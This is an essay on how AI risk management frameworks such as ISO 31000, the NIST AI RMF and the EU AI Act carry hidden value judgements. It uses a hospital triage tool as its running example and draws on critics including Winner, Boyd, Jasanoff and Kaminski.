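# Hidden value judgements in AI risk management

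## What do AI risk management processes do, and in what sense are they called neutral?

AI risk management is how an organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence finds out what could go wrong, judges how likely and how bad it would be, and decides what to do about it. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published many guides to it. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) searched for such guides in November 2022 and selected 16, nine of them from government agencies.

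Many of these guides are procedural frameworks, which prescribe steps for handling risk but not the outcomes to reach. A hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer can all follow the same steps, and so can people who disagree about what deserves protection. This has given the frameworks a reputation for neutrality, which critics dispute. Anyone who follows the steps has to decide what counts as harm, whose harm counts and how much of it is tolerable. Each answer rests on a normative commitment, meaning a stance on what is good, right, fair or worth protecting. People may state these commitments or build them into a method, where they are easy to miss because those who apply the method may never have faced them as choices.

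### The steps, in one hospital

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, gives the most general account of the process in *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. A third edition is in draft. Suppose an emergency department is thinking of buying an AI triage tool, software that uses a new arrival's symptoms and vital signs to suggest how soon a doctor should see them.

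The staff begin by setting the context. They write down what the tool is for, who will use it and on which patients, and they set the criteria for judging any risk they find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this stage determines which kinds of impact are emphasised, which outside parties are heard, how the team measures success and how much risk counts as acceptable. One of the paper's examples of a safety goal is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. A hospital with that goal will run a different assessment from one that mainly wants shorter average waits. The context should also cover foreseeable misuse. If the vendor built the tool for adults, for example, the staff should consider what happens if a nurse uses it on a child.

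In the next step, identification, the staff list what could go wrong. ISO divides each scenario into parts. A risk source is anything that can give rise to the risk, here perhaps training records from hospitals with few elderly patients. An event is a change of circumstances, such as the tool ranking an elderly woman with a heart attack as non-urgent. The consequence is the outcome that affects the hospital's objectives, such as lasting damage to her heart after a two-hour wait. A control is anything that maintains or modifies the risk, such as a nurse's power to overrule the tool, though ISO notes that controls do not always have the effect people assume.

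In the analysis, the staff assign a likelihood to each event and a severity to each consequence. They may use numbers, such as one serious misranking per 4,000 patients, or bands, such as "rare" and "major". ISO allows either, and it also allows subjective estimates of likelihood.

Evaluation compares the result with the criteria set at the start. If the hospital had decided to tolerate at most one serious misranking in 10,000 patients, then one in 4,000 is too many and the risk needs treatment. The staff might have the vendor retrain the tool, have a nurse confirm every non-urgent ranking, or drop the purchase. Treatment in ISO's broad sense also includes accepting a risk or transferring it, as when the hospital buys insurance, which protects the hospital but not its patients. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower word "mitigation" because transferring or accepting a risk does not itself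 reduce harm.

Once the tool is in use, the staff monitor it. They count misrankings, revisit their ratings, and return to an earlier step when the figures surprise them. Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout the process.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides much the same work into four functions in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that describes these functions, "map" covers establishing the context, identifying risks, and estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, "manage" covers the response, and "govern" covers the policies, roles and habits that the other functions depend on. NIST does not intend the functions as a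 checklist, and users can perform them in almost any order once they have some governance in place.

Other documents add to these steps. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation can be certified for an AI management system with policies, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. Developers of the most capable models also publish their own safety frameworks, which typically name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to particular safeguards if tests find them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging safety practice for such models often fits poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

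### Three official definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so a triage tool that cuts waiting times more than anyone had hoped falls under the definition too. A lot depends here on the objectives. A patient's injury enters the assessment because it bears on some objective of the hospital, and where the hospital has written patient safety into its objectives this happens at once. Where it has written only cost and throughput, the injury may have to come in by way of the lawsuit. (ISO does expect organisations to interact with stakeholders, among whom it counts people who merely perceive themselves to be affected, so a hospital that follows the standard has some reason to write its objectives more broadly.)

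NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The consequences can again be good or bad, but NIST lists who may suffer the bad ones: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. Harm to the patient therefore counts whether or not it affects the hospital's objectives.

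The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines risk more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, which excludes potential benefits. This definition matters more than one in a voluntary guide because the Act's requirements increase with the level of risk, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels*. Irigoyen and colleagues count medical diagnostics among the high-risk uses, for which the Act requires a documented risk management system and an assessment before the product reaches the market.

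*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project note from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), identifies an awkwardness in the EU's wording. Probability combined with severity sounds like something one can calculate, but the Act also concerns risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. If the triage tool discriminates against some patients, it is not obvious how to score the severity of that harm, or whether it belongs on the same scale as a heart attack.

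### Expected loss

None of the three definitions tells anyone how to combine probability with size. One common way is to multiply. The expected loss of an option is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the possible losses are L₁, L₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Say the hospital is comparing two triage tools, and counts as its loss the number of patients who come to serious harm in a year. With tool A there is a 70% chance that nobody does, a 25% chance that four patients do and a 5% chance that twenty do. The expected loss is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 20, which comes to 2. With tool B there is a 98% chance that nobody comes to harm and a 2% chance that a hundred patients do, perhaps because a software fault would go unnoticed for weeks. The expected loss is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 100, which is also 2.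 (Neither tool ever harms exactly two people. The figure is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable they are.)

Someone who ranks options only by expected loss, ignoring how spread out the possible losses are, is risk-neutral and has no reason to prefer either tool. A hospital board might well prefer A, for fear of the hundred, without making an arithmetic mistake. Being risk-neutral is different from being value-neutral, which means favouring no contested view of what matters. Whether ranking by expected loss is value-neutral is a separate question.

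### What NIST and others claim

NIST writes that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It considers acceptable levels of risk "highly contextual". NIST says organisations should follow the law and their sector's guidelines where these exist, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves (who should define it is disputed). Once a tolerance is set, they can use the framework to manage risks. NIST concedes that, while the difficulties of specifying tolerances remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings.

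An organisation's freedom to set its own risk tolerance has a limit. NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. So a hospital could not keep using a triage tool that was regularly killing patients, declare a high tolerance for those deaths, and still claim to be following the guidance.

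NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". "Use-case agnostic" means that the same text should serve both a hospital and a bank. This is a claim about breadth, and a framework with very strong values could also meet it if those values applied everywhere. "Rights-preserving" is a different sort of claim, because preserving rights means protecting some things against others, and people disagree about which rights exist and what may outweigh them. NIST's *Appendix D*, which lists attributes that guided the framework's development, contains the same mixture. NIST wanted the text to be "non-prescriptive", "law- and regulation-agnostic" and useful to a wide range of perspectives, but also "pro-innovation", an aim that a doctor who thinks medicine already has too much technology may not share.

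NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists safety, privacy and fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. NIST writes that when such characteristics conflict, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it will "depend on the values at play". It adds that people must use their judgement to choose the metrics and thresholds. NIST is therefore hardly claiming that its procedure keeps values out.

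NIST is not unusual. Of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues examined, 11 state their guiding principles. All 11 include "human-centred values" and human, societal and environmental wellbeing, and 10 include fairness. Few publishers of frameworks claim full value-neutrality.

AI risk management processes seem neutral partly because their wording is generic. Almost anyone can accept words like "harm", "reasonable" and "unacceptable", because each reader supplies the content. The processes also seem neutral because they leave blanks for organizations to fill in. NIST describes its framework as "outcome-focused", but many of the outcomes it lists concern documentation, such as "organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". A hospital can achieve this outcome whether it tolerates almost no misrankings or hundreds.

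Some outsiders use the word "neutral". A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised NIST for keeping politics away from science and "remaining neutral" (CNAS, 2024). The praise was for the agency and its measurement science, and had no bearing on whether each choice in the framework is value-free. It is much less clear that a fairness metric is independent of who uses it than that a metre is. In the discussion *AI Risk Management*, NIST's Elham Tabassi said instead that a risk-based approach "supports operationalizing common values". This appeals to values that people share, which suggests that the approach is not value-free.

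In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman uses cases from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that AI standards are neither neutral nor objective, because people construct them in particular institutions and under political and economic pressures. Solow-Niederman writes that standards are tempting where people disagree about values because they "seem to provide a neutral, objective way to proceed". A standard is also useful partly because it offers one best formula that people can use in different places, and the essay warns that they may be less willing to adopt the formula as it stands once they recognise the choices in it.

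Other researchers want assessments to become more objective. Xia and colleagues found that current frameworks rely mainly on questionnaires and checklists, and worried that the answers vary with the assessor's biases, beliefs and experiences. They call for "objective tools and techniques". NIST, too, asks for testing that is "objective, repeatable, or scalable". This is a sensible demand if two nurses assess the same triage tool and give it different scores for no good reason. But assessors can agree without being neutral between values. If the hospital replaced its nurses' impressions with a formula that counts only deaths, every assessor would get the same answer, but the assessment would ignore pain.

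### Three senses of neutrality

People who argue about whether risk management is neutral can easily talk past each other, because the word covers at least three properties.

A procedure has neutrality of justification if people can defend it without appealing to a contested value. For example, a hospital director might say that a risk management process helps any organisation to reach its goals, whatever they are. The director is at least trying to give a neutral defence. A director who says that the process is good because it speeds up innovation is appealing to a value that colleagues may reject.

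Neutrality of content requires that no contested value appear in the rules themselves. "Record the severity of each consequence" seems to meet this requirement. "Count every death equally, whatever the patient's age" does not, and neither does a rule that gives priority to children, because people disagree about whether a patient's age should matter.

Neutrality of effect, the most demanding property, requires that no value system does worse under the procedure than another. Suppose the hospital's form has a single line for the total number of patients harmed. The form covers the concern of a doctor who wants as few injuries as possible, but not that of a patients' group that minds most about the same people always bearing the errors. Year after year, the group's concern will tend to lose, although no rule mentions it and no one meant to exclude it.

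A process can have one of these properties and lack another. The director could defend the one-line form as simple, which sounds neutral, but the form would still not be neutral in its effects. Conversely, a rule that protects patients' privacy has a value in its content, but it may disadvantage nobody in a hospital where everyone wants privacy protected.

NIST's refusal to prescribe a risk tolerance counts in favour of neutrality of content, but its commitment to preserving rights counts against it. A defender could reply that neutrality only forbids *contested* values, and that rights, dignity and fairness are the common values Tabassi spoke of. The reply has some force, since hardly anyone favours unfair triage. But NIST observes that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may change with the application. People who agree that triage should be fair may still disagree about whether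 a fair tool is one that errs equally often for old and young patients or one that makes the fewest dangerous errors overall.

Neutrality of effect is harder to judge from the text of a framework because it depends heavily on who makes the decisions the framework leaves open. In all 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied, the assessors are people responsible for AI policy, and they assess the development team. NIST recommends a diverse internal team and engagement with communities that the system might affect, but accepts that this engagement will vary with the organisation's policies. One hospital may give a patients' group a seat on the committee that designs the assessment form, while another may leave the group unaware of a triage tool until patients encounter it.

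## Does calling a harm a risk already take a side?

ISO, NIST and the EU define risk differently, but all three treat it as the thing to manage. An older argument holds that people who want to limit a technology weaken their case as soon as they accept the word "risk". The political theorist Langdon Winner makes this argument in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), in a chapter called "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", after a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck. Winner was writing about pollution, industrial chemicals and nuclear power, and he advises environmentalists and consumer advocates to think twice before joining any debate about risk.

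### From hazard to risk

Winner imagines a deep, open pit beside the path that children take to school. Someone who calls the pit a hazard assumes that the danger is fairly easy to show and that reasonable people will agree to fill the pit or fence it off. Someone who calls it a risk raises questions about how likely a child is to fall in, how that compares with the danger of crossing the road, and what a fence would cost. Each question may be sensible, but the pit stays open while people try to answer them.

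Winner argues that "risk" ordinarily means a chance of harm as seen by someone who has weighed it against a possible gain. Investors and gamblers, for example, choose to risk their money because they hope to profit. So residents who complain about the "risks" of a chemical plant tacitly accept that they must judge the plant in light of some good it brings, and that they share in that good, though neither may be true. Winner thinks that "hazard", "danger", "peril" and "threat" carry no such suggestion.

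Once people ask how large a risk is, they need scientists, who have rules about when to accept a finding. Scientists commonly accept a link between a chemical and an illness only if chance alone would produce a pattern that strong less than 5% of the time. In a laboratory, this rule guards against false discoveries. Winner argues that when regulators borrow it, it becomes a moral rule about harm and responsibility, under which suspect practices are in effect "innocent until proven guilty".

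Winner's example is Love Canal, an abandoned chemical waste site in New York State. In a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the geneticist Dante Picciano concluded that the chemicals might be responsible for much of an apparent increase in chromosome damage among residents, and that residents faced a higher risk of cancer, miscarriage and having children with birth defects. Picciano then urged prudence in interpreting the results, because the study had no contemporary control population. This was a reasonable scientific caveat, but prudence here meant being slow to draw a conclusion, whereas a parent living near the site might have thought it prudent to move.

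Winner also asks who has to do the proving. Companies had used industrial chemicals for decades with little regard for the harm they might cause, so people came to judge new proposals by the levels of pollution they were used to. Anyone who wanted cleaner air had to make the case for change, and estimates of what it would cost supplied further reasons to hesitate. Winner calls the result conservative, in the sense that it favours the status quo, and blames the concept of risk itself as well as those who exploit it. Mobil Oil, for instance, ran an advertisement that listed bathtubs and stairs among life's dangers and mocked calls for a "risk-free society". Winner could not recall anyone making such a call. (Some officials did come close. According to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, the "one in a million" standard in US regulation goes back to the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, looking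 for a number that was essentially equivalent to zero.)

Winner grants that many risk analysts had admirable aims, and does not allege a conspiracy. Winner thought the word "risk" suited the early worries about recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources, because the uncertainty about possible accidents was so great. But it would be a poor word for the question of whether people should take control of human evolution. A society used to discussing biotechnology as a risk might approve any genetic change unless someone could show a substantial, quantifiable danger.

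### How regulators came to speak of risk

Winner dates the change of vocabulary to the 1970s, and the legal scholar William Boyd broadly agrees in *Genealogies of Risk* (2012), which traces US health, safety and environmental law from the 1930s. Until the mid-1970s, officials mostly worked with ideas of safety, hazard and endangerment, and thought quantitative risk assessment too uncertain to base decisions on. By the early 1980s the method was prominent, and safety had come to mean acceptable risk. Besides politics, one cause was better analytical techniques, which revealed far more potential harm than officials had known about. Boyd finds that the precautionary approach and the risk approach both struggled with this. For example, a rule that food must contain no trace of a poison becomes harder to follow when chemists can detect smaller traces.

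In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled on a workplace limit for benzene set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It held that the agency had to establish a significant risk before it could regulate a toxic substance at work. *With Regard for Persons* (Boyd, 2023) recounts how OSHA, the EPA and the FDA all adopted formal quantitative risk assessment after the ruling. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, endorsed the method in a report that drew partly on an industry campaign. The council called for a strict separation between assessing risks, which it saw as largely scientific, and managing them, which involves values.

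Officials now needed much more evidence to show harm. Boyd argues that companies had pushed for risk assessment because it could slow down or stop precautionary rules. But William Ruckelshaus, who returned to run the EPA in 1983, believed that a better approach to risk would restore the public's trust in the agency. In *De-Risking Environmental Law*, Boyd describes risk assessment as the foundation of the EPA's major programmes on toxic chemicals, pollution and hazardous waste over the last forty years.

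This history supports Winner's claim about standards of proof, because the standard rose and the regulator had to meet it. It is weaker evidence that risk assessment by itself reduced protection. Inflation had made several presidents anxious about the cost of regulation, and the head of OSHA whom Reagan appointed in 1981 withdrew dozens of rules. An agency with that sort of leadership would probably have slowed down whatever terms it used for harms. Boyd now wants officials to act on simple signs of hazard, add safety factors to allow for what they do not know, and revise their decisions as evidence comes in.

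Sheila Jasanoff works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make knowledge and technology and how these shape society. The title of Jasanoff's *The Songlines of Risk* (1999) comes from Bruce Chatwin's account of an Aboriginal Australian belief that people had to sing the land before it could exist. Jasanoff proposes that industrial societies similarly perceive the threats they can express as a risk assessment. Describing a problem as a risk "rules out other possible ways of talking about harms". It also gives some people authority as experts and treats others as irrelevant or incompetent, a point for which Jasanoff cites Winner.

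Risk assessors tend to locate danger in objects, because objects are easier to manage than people. One of Jasanoff's examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. During the commission's investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman drew headlines by showing how a rubber seal behaved in the cold. The commission as a whole blamed a management structure that had failed to pass engineers' concerns upwards, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later found responsibility spread through the whole system. If hospital staff record an AI triage tool as the source of risk, they could make a similar mistake. They may test the software carefully but never ask why a patient it ranks wrongly has to wait two hours.

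Jasanoff's account differs from Winner's in two respects. First, she argues that attitudes to risk vary with culture. Americans fear cancer more than the British do, and the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans. If people respond so differently to the same facts, it is harder to believe that the concept of risk pushes every society in one direction. Second, Jasanoff is more hopeful about reform. By the late 1990s, US advisory bodies were recommending that scientific analysis and public deliberation go together from the start, and that people be free to revise the original framing of a problem. Winner thinks critics would do better to avoid debating harms in terms of risk, but on Jasanoff's view it may be possible to change how risk is framed.

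### The "policy baggage" of AI law

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski applied this kind of criticism to AI. Kaminski found that the EU's data protection law, its draft AI Act, a US federal bill, a Washington State bill and NIST's framework were converging on risk regulation, which the article calls "neither inevitable nor a neutral tool". Lawmakers had borrowed risk regulation from other fields of law, and its tools brought what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", the habits and troubles they had acquired in those fields.

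One of these habits is to assume that people will use the technology. Kaminski adopts the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for an approach that tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom considers that they might do better without it. For example, a risk assessment of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend will look for errors and bias in the predictions. But making the predictions more accurate does not settle whether judges should sentence one person on the basis of statistics about others.

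Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count. Keeping a toxic chemical below a set level is easier than making sure an AI system is fair. Officials can count crashes and wrong doses of medicine, but Kaminski doubts that anyone could test for injuries to dignity or autonomy against the "probabilistic thresholds" in the draft AI Act. Officials may leave out harms they cannot count. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk.

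A number can also contain a hidden decision. When regulators used animal studies to judge how dangerous a chemical in food was to people, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, based more on intuition than on science. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar Kaminski draws on, calls it a "science charade" when experts present policy choices as technical judgements. Wagner also found that agencies tended to delay where the law told them to base decisions on science, and that the delays were spread evenly across administrations, whatever their politics. This helps with the difficulty in Boyd's history, since hostile governments alone would not produce such a pattern.

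Risk regulation often does not compensate people who are harmed. It aims to reduce harm across a population, and a careful record of the triage tool's dangers does not help a woman whose heart attack the tool has already ranked as non-urgent. None of the laws that Kaminski examined protects companies from being sued, but US tort law covers few of the privacy harms that AI can cause, because their cause is hard to prove and many are small or involve no physical injury. Regulation can also block lawsuits, as when the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal regulation of medical devices displaced claims under state law. Regulators also learn from lawsuits where their rules have failed, so a system without lawsuits may be slower to correct itself.

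Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, and does not want lawmakers to abandon it. The article also shows that the term covers very different practices. US environmental law requires a published assessment before a project begins, so that the public can argue about it. Under enterprise risk management, the model behind NIST's framework, a company assesses its own risks and outsiders may never see the result. Two organisations can use the same vocabulary while giving affected people very different amounts of influence.

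### What AI policy texts contain

If Winner and Kaminski are right, documents about AI risk should tend to take the technology's adoption for granted. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 US states for committees set up by the state to study AI, found 31, and analysed the 18 reports that existed. They scored each report on nine areas, such as health and education, giving it 0 if it did not mention benefits in that area, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them substantively. They scored risks in the same way.

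The 18 reports scored higher for benefits than for risks in every area. In government services they together scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and in health they scored 23 and 17. None of them mentioned a risk in agriculture. The reports tended to present AI as unavoidable and largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing it. New Jersey's report warned that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outside participants who informed that report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

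The findings fit Kaminski's account of techno-correctionism, but they cannot show that talk of risk caused the tilt towards benefits. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a motive, and a committee looking for growth would probably dwell on benefits whatever words it used. The study had no comparison group of reports framed in terms of hazards instead. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as substantive. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that by scoring benefits against risks they adopted part of the framing they criticise.

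The results are mixed for harms that are hard to count. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the state reports with a database of AI risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research. Loss of human agency and autonomy appeared in a third of those documents and 5% of the reports, as one would expect from Kaminski's argument. But unfair discrimination, which is also hard to measure, appeared in 61% of the reports and 63% of the documents. Evidently, state officials can pay attention to a contested harm when it is already a familiar political issue.

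In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) read a smaller sample more closely, choosing one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI more capable than people could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI to develop faster. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared what the texts say about the future, the social order, the role of science and technology, and how much people can still influence events.

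Andreessen's text treats risk-taking as a virtue and dismisses critics as Luddites, much like the business culture Winner described, which admires those who take chances and scorns those with qualms. DAIR comes closest to Winner's own position because it insists on people's right to refuse harmful systems. MIRI belongs to a camp that usually describes its concern as "existential risk", yet it wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, so in this camp, at least, speaking of risk has not led to acceptance.

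Winner might answer that MIRI is describing a danger to remove, whatever word it uses. That would save the theory, but only by counting every demand for a halt as talk of hazards, which makes it true by definition that talk of risks never leads to one. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine a single text from each camp, so their study can show that an exception exists but not how common it is. They also do not trace how such narratives reach policymakers.

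### Testing Winner's argument

Winner's claim that the word "risk" implies weighing a harm against a possible gain is the easiest part of his argument to doubt. People say that an unvaccinated child is at risk of measles without suggesting that the child has weighed anything up or stands to gain. The dictionary definition that Kaminski quotes treats "risk" as a synonym of "peril", one of the words Winner recommends instead. The AI Act's definition of risk doesn't mention benefits. Kaminski agrees with Winner that "risk" suggests something people choose to undertake. It often does in business or gambling, but the word has several other uses.

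Calling a harm a hazard or a threat also takes a side. "Hazard" suggests that the danger is established and that someone ought to remove it, which a developer may reasonably dispute. Talk of threats can serve powerful institutions as well as their critics. Winner observes that the military gained support for expensive weapons by playing on fears of vaguely defined enemies. The example of an open pit makes the choice of word look simpler than it usually is, because nobody benefits from an open pit.

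Going without a technology can also harm people. Suppose that nurses working alone seriously misjudge the urgency of one emergency patient in 2,500, while nurses using the AI tool misjudge one in 4,000. Among 100,000 patients a year, that is 40 errors without the tool and 25 with it. A hospital that rejects the tool as a hazard accepts 15 more errors a year, which are easy to overlook because the hospital has always made errors of this kind.

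The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this kind of objection for years, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a principle of avoiding risk cannot guide regulators because they face risks on both sides of a decision. Forbidding a product, for example, may expose people to risks from whatever they use instead. Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) criticizes this school but quotes its central claim that regulation cannot be evidence-based "without assessing both costs and benefits" and being as quantitative as possible.

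The first half of that claim is hard to dispute. Winner's advice to name a harm directly and get rid of it works for acid rain only if somebody has also considered what the power stations were for. The demand to be as quantitative as possible does not follow as easily. A hospital can recognise that refusing the tool has drawbacks without quantifying each one, and if it counts only errors, it may miss problems that worry Kaminski, such as patients having no way to challenge a ranking. Comparing 40 errors with 25 also does not show whether the same people suffer them. Sunstein's argument also does not settle what should happen while the evidence is still poor, which is when Winner and Boyd see most of the damage.

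Risk law can block a technology without making critics prove their case, which counts against the idea that to speak of risk is to accept the technology. The FDA keeps a new medicine off the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a reactor from operating, until the applicant has shown that it is safe enough. Kaminski counts both as precautionary risk regulation. The AI Act also bans some uses outright. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, lists among them social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. Even NIST's voluntary guide calls for a halt when risks are catastrophic.

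The burden of proof therefore depends on which default lawmakers choose, and the word "risk" is compatible with either. For most AI systems, the default is the one Winner feared. Kaminski found very little in AI law that resembles licensing. Even some of the bans Fry lists, such as the one on manipulative techniques, apply only where a system causes "significant harm", so someone has to establish the harm first. When NIST advises a halt, it lets the organisation that built the system decide whether the risk is bad enough to justify one.

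Winner was right about standards of proof, and the benzene ruling is the clearest evidence. Requiring scientific confidence before anyone may act favours whatever is already in use, even when all the scientists are honest. The complaint that talk of risk crowds out other questions also has some merit, although the state reports show only a correlation. NIST does provide for a decision about whether to go ahead at all, but a hospital may reach that point with a long list of ways the triage tool could fail and no record of anyone asking whether the money would be better spent on another doctor.

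## What counts as an impact, and how are different harms compared?

An impact is the consequence of an event as recorded in a risk management process, and severity is the size of that impact. Before the hospital's staff can rate the impact of misranking a patient, they must decide whose losses to list, which might be only the patients' or also the nurses' and the hospital's. They must also decide which kinds of loss count, since a woman who waits two hours with a heart attack may suffer lasting damage, pain, fear and the experience of being ignored. Finally, they must decide how to compare these losses with one another and with the loss of money.

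Many organisations compare different harms using a table of severity levels. A hospital's table might define "major" as permanent injury to one patient, a loss of $1 million or a week of hostile press coverage. All three then get the same rating, and the same committee will treat them with the same urgency, even if nobody on the staff believes that a permanent injury is exactly as bad as a week of hostile coverage.

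### Whose losses

Under ISO's definition of risk, harm to a patient counts through its effect on the hospital's objectives. Similarly, NIST's draft guide *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), opened for comment in October 2026, recommends that organisations manage technology risks in the context of their "broader mission and business objectives". According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this means expressing such risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" that executives can compare with their other risks. The guide covers AI under the name "super intelligence", which NIST now also uses for its AI work on the topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026).

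Suppose the triage tool misranks ten patients in a year and each suffers lasting heart damage. Three of them sue, and the hospital expects to pay each $500,000, so the financial impact is $1.5 million. If none of the ten had sued, perhaps because they were poor or because nobody told them that software had ranked them, the same injuries might have cost the hospital nothing. The figure measures the hospital's financial exposure rather than the harm to patients, so hiring better lawyers could reduce it without helping any of them.

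The legal cost also depends on what courts recognise. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) write in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that US courts now find algorithmic harms "non-cognizable", meaning the courts do not treat them as injuries they can address. An organisation that counts only its legal exposure would therefore record these harms as zero, however much people mind them. The paper proposes using impact assessments to give the public procedural rights, including standing in court and a chance to contest the developer's documents.

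Translating harms into the organisation's own terms is defensible. A hospital board has to choose between fixing the software and fixing the roof, and a risk that only the IT department understands may get no money. "Mission" can cover patient care, and a hospital's reputation usually suffers when it injures people. The hospital could also use NIST's AI framework alongside the draft guide, and under that framework harm to individuals counts whether or not it also harms the organisation. Translation becomes a problem when the board sees only the translated figure.

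### Stand-ins for harm

In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, much the same group (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) questions whether impacts are ever the same as harms. They looked at how people assess impacts on the environment, human rights, privacy and public budgets, and argue that an impact is a proxy for harm that institutions can measure and act on. For example, someone assessing a factory's effect on a river estimates the level of pollutants with and without the factory. People downstream may fall ill, lose crops or lose a place to swim, but the measurement includes none of this. The assessment is also partly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe the river as it would have been without the factory.

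On this account, people settle what counts as an impact by negotiation. One party, the "actor", proposes a project and describes its effects. Another, the "forum", questions that description and may demand changes. The two need categories of impact that both can use, and people outside the negotiation have little say in what those categories are. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues call defining an impact "an ethical choice" that puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'.

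Sometimes the actor and the forum are the same organisation. In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its role in the conflict in Myanmar, from which 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants followed UN standards and recorded an "actual impact" on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Metcalf and colleagues found that the consultants' report did not mention the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide twice, once in describing Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once in describing how Facebook might help victims. Facebook removed accounts linked to the army, including that of its commander-in-chief, after the assessment and public pressure, but no outside body had the power to require this or anything further.

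The paper's other main case is a tool that helped officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would report the child again if officials did not investigate, and whether officials would place the child in foster care if they did. Both outcomes are things that institutions do, so the tool could miss a child whose injuries nobody reported, a point Metcalf and colleagues take from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. Eubanks also considered the system that produced the data unfair, and the tool used that system's past decisions to predict its future ones.

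A better stand-in can make a large difference. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes an algorithm, widely used in US hospitals, that used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who received extra support. Researchers were able to find the fault because they could compare cost with another measure of illness.

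Assessors do not always have an independent way to check whether they have found the possible harms. Metcalf and colleagues describe an "assessor's regress", in which an assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but assessors need an assessment to find out what those harms are. They think that only a legitimate forum can end the regress, by bringing engineers, regulators, social scientists and affected people to a consensus. This would probably lengthen the list of harms, since people harmed by a system know things that its designers do not. The list might still be incomplete, and consensus may be hard to reach when participants want different things protected.

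Metcalf and colleagues chose cases in which the stand-in failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Their paper also includes a more encouraging example, the Gender Shades project, which measured the error rates of commercial facial recognition systems and found the worst results for women with darker skin. A year later, the systems it had named were significantly less biased than systems it had not examined. An error rate is a narrow measure of unfair treatment, but here it was enough to put pressure on the companies.

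### Dignity and privacy

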